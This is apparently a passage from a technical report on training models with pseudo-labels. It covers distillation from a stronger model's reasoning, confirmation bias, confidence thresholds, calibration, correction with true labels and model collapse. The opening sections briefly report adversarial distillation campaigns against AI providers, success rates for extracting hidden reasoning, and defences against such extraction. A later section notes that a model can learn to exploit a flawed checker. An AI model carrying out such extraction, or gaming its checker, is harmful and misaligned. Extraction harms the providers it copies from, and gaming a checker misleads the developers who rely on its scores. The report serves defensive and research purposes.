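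The benchmark also has known faults. Some of its tests check for a particular string or function name instead of whether the program works, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026). OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Both students took the same test, so a fault that affects them equally shouldn't change the gap much. But if Opus 4.8 had memorised details of some solutions, a student trained on its full reasoning might learn more of them than one trained on summaries, and the gap would then overstate the difference in programming ability.

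OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports the same order in the company's own experiment, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. On coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

Both companies also report how well they keep the reasoning hidden. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

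Neither figure measures how much less accurate the resulting students are. Cutting the number of Wikipedia queries by 90% made Krishna and colleagues' copies much less accurate. But a large campaign may have data to spare. One percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax is still 130,000, nearly six times the number of correct solutions that taught Yu and colleagues' students so much.

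Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests and that some developers have to update their software. The company has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, according to 许. O'Shei opposes hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and use them to notice when an automated process is going wrong, sometimes early enough to prevent damage.

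## How can reliance on pseudo-labels be limited?

The best protection against lost accuracy is a modest set of true labels. A developer can train on them, use them to correct the pseudo-labels, and test whether adding more pseudo-labels still helps. Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels or giving them less weight also works in many experiments, but neither method removes the labelling model's confident mistakes. The best share of pseudo-labels varies by task.

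### The advice from the chip-design experiment

Xie and colleagues briefly discuss authorised labelling among the problems they expect in the future. As predictors become common, they write, developers will use existing ones to label data for new ones, and some loss of accuracy is "unavoidable". They cite the drop from 0.806 to 0.796 as evidence. They advise developers to be aware of the loss and "avoid overuse of pseudo-labels", but they don't say how much use is too much or how to find out. "Unavoidable" is too strong, since their own mixed model, which had some true labels, scored higher than the victim model.

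Xie and colleagues also suggest two checks that may be more useful in practice: having a predictor refuse to answer, or at least give a warning, when a layout is too unlike its training data, and treating low confidence as a warning. They meant these checks for users of predictors, but a developer could use them to decide which layouts need true labels. They offer both as directions for research and don't test either as a filter.

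### Confirmation bias

Relying on pseudo-labels is riskiest when a model labels its own training data. Suppose a half-trained network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for dog. The pseudo-label is "dog", so the next round of training raises that probability, perhaps to 0.8. The network then labels the photograph "dog" again, and may do the same for photographs of similar cats. Researchers call this confirmation bias. A separate, fixed teacher also passes on its mistakes, but its labels don't change in response to the student's predictions.

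Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They gave a network 500 true labels and about 44,500 unlabelled images. The network trained on the true labels for ten passes, then labelled the other images itself and updated these soft labels after every pass. Each batch of 100 images typically contained only one true label.

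They tried two remedies. The first was to repeat truly labelled images so that every batch had at least 16. The second was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by blending pairs of images and their labels. For example, 70% of a cat picture plus 30% of a dog picture gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The table shows error rates on held-out images.

| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
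|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 true labels, the two remedies together removed about three quarters of the errors. With 4,000, requiring a minimum number of true labels in each batch made little difference, because an average batch already contained about nine.

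Arazo and colleagues also varied the minimum, using mixup throughout:

| True labels per batch of 100, at least | CIFAR-10, 500 true labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 true labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| 8 | 13.14% | 7.18% | 42.32% |
| 16 | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |
| 32 | 14.58% | 7.06% | 39.62% |
| 64 | 19.40% | 8.20% | 46.28% |

A minimum of 64 was worse than 16 in all three columns, probably because the network saw the same few labelled images too often and the unlabelled ones too rarely. The best minimum was 8 in one column and 16 in the other two, but these figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The architecture also matters. With 500 true labels and a minimum of 16, a different network still had an error rate of 29.50%. Adding random colour changes and dropout, which randomly switches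 off units during training, reduced it to 10.94%.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) reports that the developers of FixMatch and Noisy Student got better results with more unlabelled images per batch. For FixMatch, the loss function explains much of the difference. Arazo and colleagues added up the loss over all the images in a batch, so each extra pseudo-label reduced the relative weight of the true labels. FixMatch averages the losses on true labels and pseudo-labels separately and then adds the averages, so extra pseudo-labels don't change the weight of the true labels. A ratio of labelled to unlabelled images that works with one loss function may therefore fail with another.

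### Giving pseudo-labels less weight

A developer can also control that weight directly, as Lee did with the factor α on the average pseudo-label loss. Its schedule was:

α(t) = 0 for t < 100
α(t) = 3 × (t − 100)/500 for 100 ≤ t < 600
α(t) = 3 for t ≥ 600

Here t is the number of passes through the data. At pass 350, for example, α is 1.5. The delay lets the network learn from true labels first, so fewer of its own labels are wrong when they start to affect training.

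The final weight of 3 is shared among all the pseudo-labels. In the experiment with 100 true labels, about 59,000 images had pseudo-labels. Each true label had a weight of 1/100 and each pseudo-label a weight of 3/59,000, so a true label still counted about 200 times as much as a pseudo-label.

Pseudo-labels helped less when more true labels were available. They reduced the error rate on handwritten digits from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 true labels, but only from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000.

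Lee calls the schedule very important but doesn't compare it with a constant weight, so the experiment is clearer evidence for using pseudo-labels than for raising α gradually. FixMatch found that raising the weight was unnecessary, probably because its method does something similar automatically.

### Keeping only confident pseudo-labels

In FixMatch, the network labels a slightly altered copy of each image, which may be flipped or shifted. If its confidence is at least τ, it then trains on that label with a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, set τ to 0.95. The loss on M unlabelled images is

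L = (1/M) Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ τ] × (−log p(ŷ))

where q(u) is the set of probabilities for the slightly altered image, ŷ is its top class, and p(ŷ) is the probability the network gives that class for the distorted copy. The bracket equals 1 if the label passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

The sum is divided by all M images, including the rejected ones. If 45 of 448 images pass early in training, the pseudo-labels have about a tenth of their full influence. As the network becomes more confident, more images pass and the influence grows, much as it does under Lee's schedule.

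With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of about 5%, compared with 50% for Lee's method in the same code. In a test on one set of 250 labels, a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, while raising the threshold, τ, to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity.

The threshold accounts for only part of the method's accuracy. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing, even though they still used pseudo-labels. Accuracy also depended heavily on which images had true labels. With one labelled image per class, the network reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were typical of their classes, but only 10% when they were outliers.

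A fixed threshold may reject nearly all the images of a difficult class. *FlexMatch* (2021) lowers the threshold for classes that the network has learned less well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, instead calculate every threshold from the network's current predictions:

threshold for class c = average confidence × (average probability of c / highest average probability of any class)

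Suppose a network's average confidence on recent unlabelled images is 0.90, and the average probability it assigns is 0.12 for ships, the highest of any class, and 0.08 for cats. The confidence threshold for using a pseudo-label is then 0.90 for ships and 0.60 for cats, because the cat average is two-thirds of the ship average. All thresholds start low and rise as the network becomes more confident.

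Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on several image collections. One of these, STL-10, includes 100,000 unlabelled photographs, some of which belong to none of its ten classes. The table gives error rates, with the number of true labels in the headings.

| | STL-10, 40 | STL-10, 1,000 | SVHN, 40 | CIFAR-100, 400 | CIFAR-100, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 35.97% | 6.25% | 3.81% | 46.42% | 22.20% |
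| FlexMatch | 29.15% | 5.77% | 8.19% | 39.94% | 21.90% |
| FreeMatch | 15.56% | 5.63% | 1.97% | 37.98% | 21.68% |
| True labels for every image | unavailable | unavailable | 2.13% | 19.30% | 19.30% |

Adaptive thresholds helped most when true labels were very scarce. They can also make results worse, as FlexMatch's did on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Wang and colleagues had to keep FreeMatch's thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95 on this dataset because lower ones interfered with early training.

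The last row gives a rough idea of the label penalty. With 400 true labels, FreeMatch's error rate on CIFAR-100 was 18.7 points higher than the error rate from training on all of them. With 10,000, it was 2.4 points higher. Wang and colleagues report the best result from any point in each training run, so a developer who has to choose when to stop should expect somewhat worse results.

### When confidence is misleading

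A confidence threshold works only if confident labels are usually right. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 95% of the labels it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues found in *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) that training on pseudo-labels increases the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

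On CIFAR-100 with 200 true labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 31.28% and a calibration error of 27.77 points. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%, but its accuracy was only 69%. Many wrong labels would then pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

The training method helps to cause this. When the network chooses the same class for both copies of an image, the loss is −log of its highest probability, which keeps falling until that probability reaches 1, whether or not the class is correct. Mishra and colleagues found that the two copies got the same class for more than 80% of the unlabelled images used in training. Their remedy is to penalise large gaps between the network's raw scores:

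penalty = Σₖ max(0, highest score − score of class k − m)

With a margin m of 10, for example, scores of 14 and 2 are 12 apart and add 2 to the penalty. In the CIFAR-100 test, the penalty reduced the calibration error to 21.56 points and the error rate to 27.57%, but the network was still badly overconfident. The penalty lowered the error rate in 16 of 18 comparisons across three methods and three image collections.

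A single confidence score also doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. Two images can both have a top probability of 0.7, with the other 0.3 on a single rival class for one image and spread over many classes for the other. *CoVar* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods don't treat this difference separately, and uses it to help select pseudo-labels.

A developer who has some true labels can check calibration by sorting held-out predictions by confidence and counting how many are right in each band. If only 150 of 200 predictions above 0.95 are correct, 25% of the labels that pass a 0.95 threshold will be wrong. But the check covers only inputs like the held-out ones. Shafran and colleagues' victim model was highly confident about many random images, so a filter tuned on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones.

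### Correcting pseudo-labels with true ones

True labels can also show which way the pseudo-labels are wrong. Suppose someone wants to know what share of 10,000 photographs show cats. A classifier labels all of them and finds 5,600 cats, or 56%. People then label a random 500, which the classifier didn't train on. They find 250 cats, while the classifier found 290 in the same 500 because it had labelled 45 dogs as cats and 5 cats as dogs.

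| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 250/500 | 50% |
| Pseudo-labels only | 5,600/10,000 | 56% |
| Pseudo-labels, with true labels replacing 500 of them | (5,600 − 290 + 250)/10,000 | 55.6% |
| Corrected pseudo-labels | 56% − (58% − 50%) | 48% |

Replacing 500 pseudo-labels with true ones hardly changes the estimate, because the other 9,500 are still biased. The correction instead assumes that the classifier overcounts cats by about 8 percentage points everywhere, as it did in the sample. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the true labels alone. Getting the same precision from true labels alone would require labeling about 1,200 photographs.

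This is the basic calculation behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to calculate confidence intervals from a mixture of true and predicted labels. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use the same idea to train a model. Their loss is

L = (average loss on pseudo-labels, all inputs) − (average loss on pseudo-labels, truly labelled inputs) + (average loss on true labels)

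If the pseudo-labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel and the model learns from all the data. If they are poor, the first two terms nearly cancel when both sets are large, and the model learns mainly from the true labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary mixing, by contrast, can remain biased however much data the developer adds.

"Robust" here means that the correction is right on average, but it can still make an estimate less precise. If the classifier in the cat example guessed at random, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the classifier. The truly labelled inputs must also be a random sample of all the inputs, or the developer must be able to weight them to match. If the labelling model was trained on those same true labels, it will look too accurate on them, so Zhu and colleagues recommend splitting the data.

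The results are mixed. On 100 classes from ImageNet, with one architecture, the corrected loss was 5.5 points more accurate than ordinary mixing when 20% of the images had true labels, and 5.3 points more accurate when 80% did. On a much smaller version of the dataset, the two methods were never more than 0.7 points apart, and each was ahead in some comparisons. In a test of detecting objects with a car's laser scanner, the corrected loss scored 12.30 and ordinary mixing 11.60 with a sixteenth of the true labels, but with a quarter of them the corrected loss scored lower, at 27.48 to 28.36. Using the formula directly also made training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues introduced the correction gradually or only at the end.

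I would use the correction to count or measure something whenever the labelling model is reasonably accurate. I would also try it when training a neural network, but I would compare the results with those from ordinary mixing.

### Labels that pass through several generations

The controls so far apply to one round of training. Some developers use a model's outputs to train a second model, then use the second model's outputs to train a third. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known study, in which Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that rare events disappear and models' behaviour becomes much narrower when models train indiscriminately on generated data. Researchers call this model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which showed that collapse doesn't occur if the generated data accumulate alongside the real data,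 according to *Grounded Scaling* (2026).

A simple calculation shows why keeping the old data matters so much. Suppose each model estimates the average height of a population. The first uses 1,000 real measurements and has an expected squared error of E. It then generates 1,000 heights for the next model, with the same spread as the real ones but centered on its own estimate.

If each model is fitted only to the newest heights, every generation adds an error of E, so the error after k generations is kE. If each model averages all the heights so far, the newest batch at generation k has a weight of 1/k and adds E/k². The total is then E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65E.

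| Generation | Newest data only | All data so far | The same amount of data as "all so far", but all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | E |
| 10 | 10E | 1.55E | 0.10E |
| 100 | 100E | 1.63E | 0.01E |

Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. If collapse means that models keep getting worse until they are useless, accumulation prevents it in this example. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of real data would give. By that definition, accumulation does not prevent collapse here, because the error after ten generations is about 15 times as large as with real data. The generated heights do little harm, but they add no information about the population.

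The same distinction helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is inevitable when generated data fully replace real data, but no longer inevitable when even 1% of the data is real. Both claims can hold because a little real data can stop errors from growing without limit even when generated data keep them from shrinking to zero. Neither percentage is a safe ratio for a practical project, because both come from simplified mathematical models.

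The height example also leaves out systematic errors. Suppose each model adds 1 centimetre to every height it generates. The tenth model is then 9 centimetres too high if it is trained on only the newest data and 1.9 centimetres too high if it is trained on all the data. By the hundredth model, the errors are 99 and 4.2 centimetres, so accumulating data slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

Pseudo-labelling is usually safer than generating whole examples, because the inputs are real and unusual ones stay in the dataset. But a rare class can still disappear from the labels if every generation of models mislabels it as a common one.

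Recent work therefore focuses on checking generated data before reusing it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which a checked subset was much better for training than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. Filtering doesn't always help, as the experiments with reasoning models showed. Its value probably depends on how many errors it removes and how many useful examples it discards.

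A flawed checker also introduces its own errors. *Grounded Scaling* argues that checking moves the problem to the checker, because the model gradually learns whatever the checker approves. If ε measures how far the checker's judgements are from the truth, and scores run from 0 to 1, the model's true score can be lower than the checker's score by up to √(2ε), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.005. But a developer can measure the checker's errors on held-out cases, including ones chosen to fool it.

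*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that combines several of these precautions. In each round, a strong labeller answers a selected set of new questions, and these answers are added to all the earlier ones. The next model is trained from the original base model instead of the previous round's model, so it inherits errors only through the data.

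### A short procedure

No study cited here tests the following steps as a package. Some have experimental support, and others are my judgement.

1. **Keep a test set with true labels.** Nobody should train on it, and related inputs, such as layouts of the same circuit, should stay on one side of the split. A second held-out set is needed for choosing settings, because repeated choices make the results on it look too good. This is standard practice, but it can be expensive. Lee chose settings with 1,000 labelled images in an experiment that trained on only 100, and Arazo and colleagues used 5,000 alongside 500. A project with very few true labels may not be able to match their results.

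2. **Train a small comparison model on true labels.** Take a few thousand inputs that the labelling model hasn't trained on, and obtain both true labels and pseudo-labels for them. Then train two identical models, one on each kind of label. The fresh inputs are essential, because experiments show that models label their own training data almost perfectly. The size of the sample is a matter of judgement and budget.

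3. **Estimate the label penalty.** Suppose the two models are 84% and 81% accurate on 1,000 test inputs, so the penalty is 3 points. If exactly one of them is right on 100 of those inputs, the margin of error is about 2 points, before allowing for randomness in training. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows how large that randomness is. The calculation is ordinary statistics, but applying the result to a larger project requires judgement. The penalty may grow with more data, as mistakes caused by scarce data fade and those caused by wrong labels remain. Running the comparison at two sizes gives some warning of this.

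4. **Add pseudo-labels only while held-out accuracy improves.** Start with all the true labels, then add an equal number of pseudo-labels, then twice as many, and so on. Stop when the gain is smaller than the margin of error, and check rare classes separately. The experiments by Arazo and colleagues support testing several mixtures, since both too few and too many true labels per batch did harm. Doubling the number each time is only a convenient choice. If accuracy stops improving, the next part of the budget is probably better spent on true labels for inputs where the labelling model is unsure or often wrong.

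5. **Record where every label came from.** Useful details include the labelling model and its version, the date, its confidence, and whether anyone checked the answer. This step rests mainly on judgement, although *Context Collapse* lists identifying generated content among the proposed defences against collapse. If a labelling model later turns out to mistake cats in snow for dogs, the developer can find its labels and replace them. Without the record, the next model may train on those labels as if they were true.
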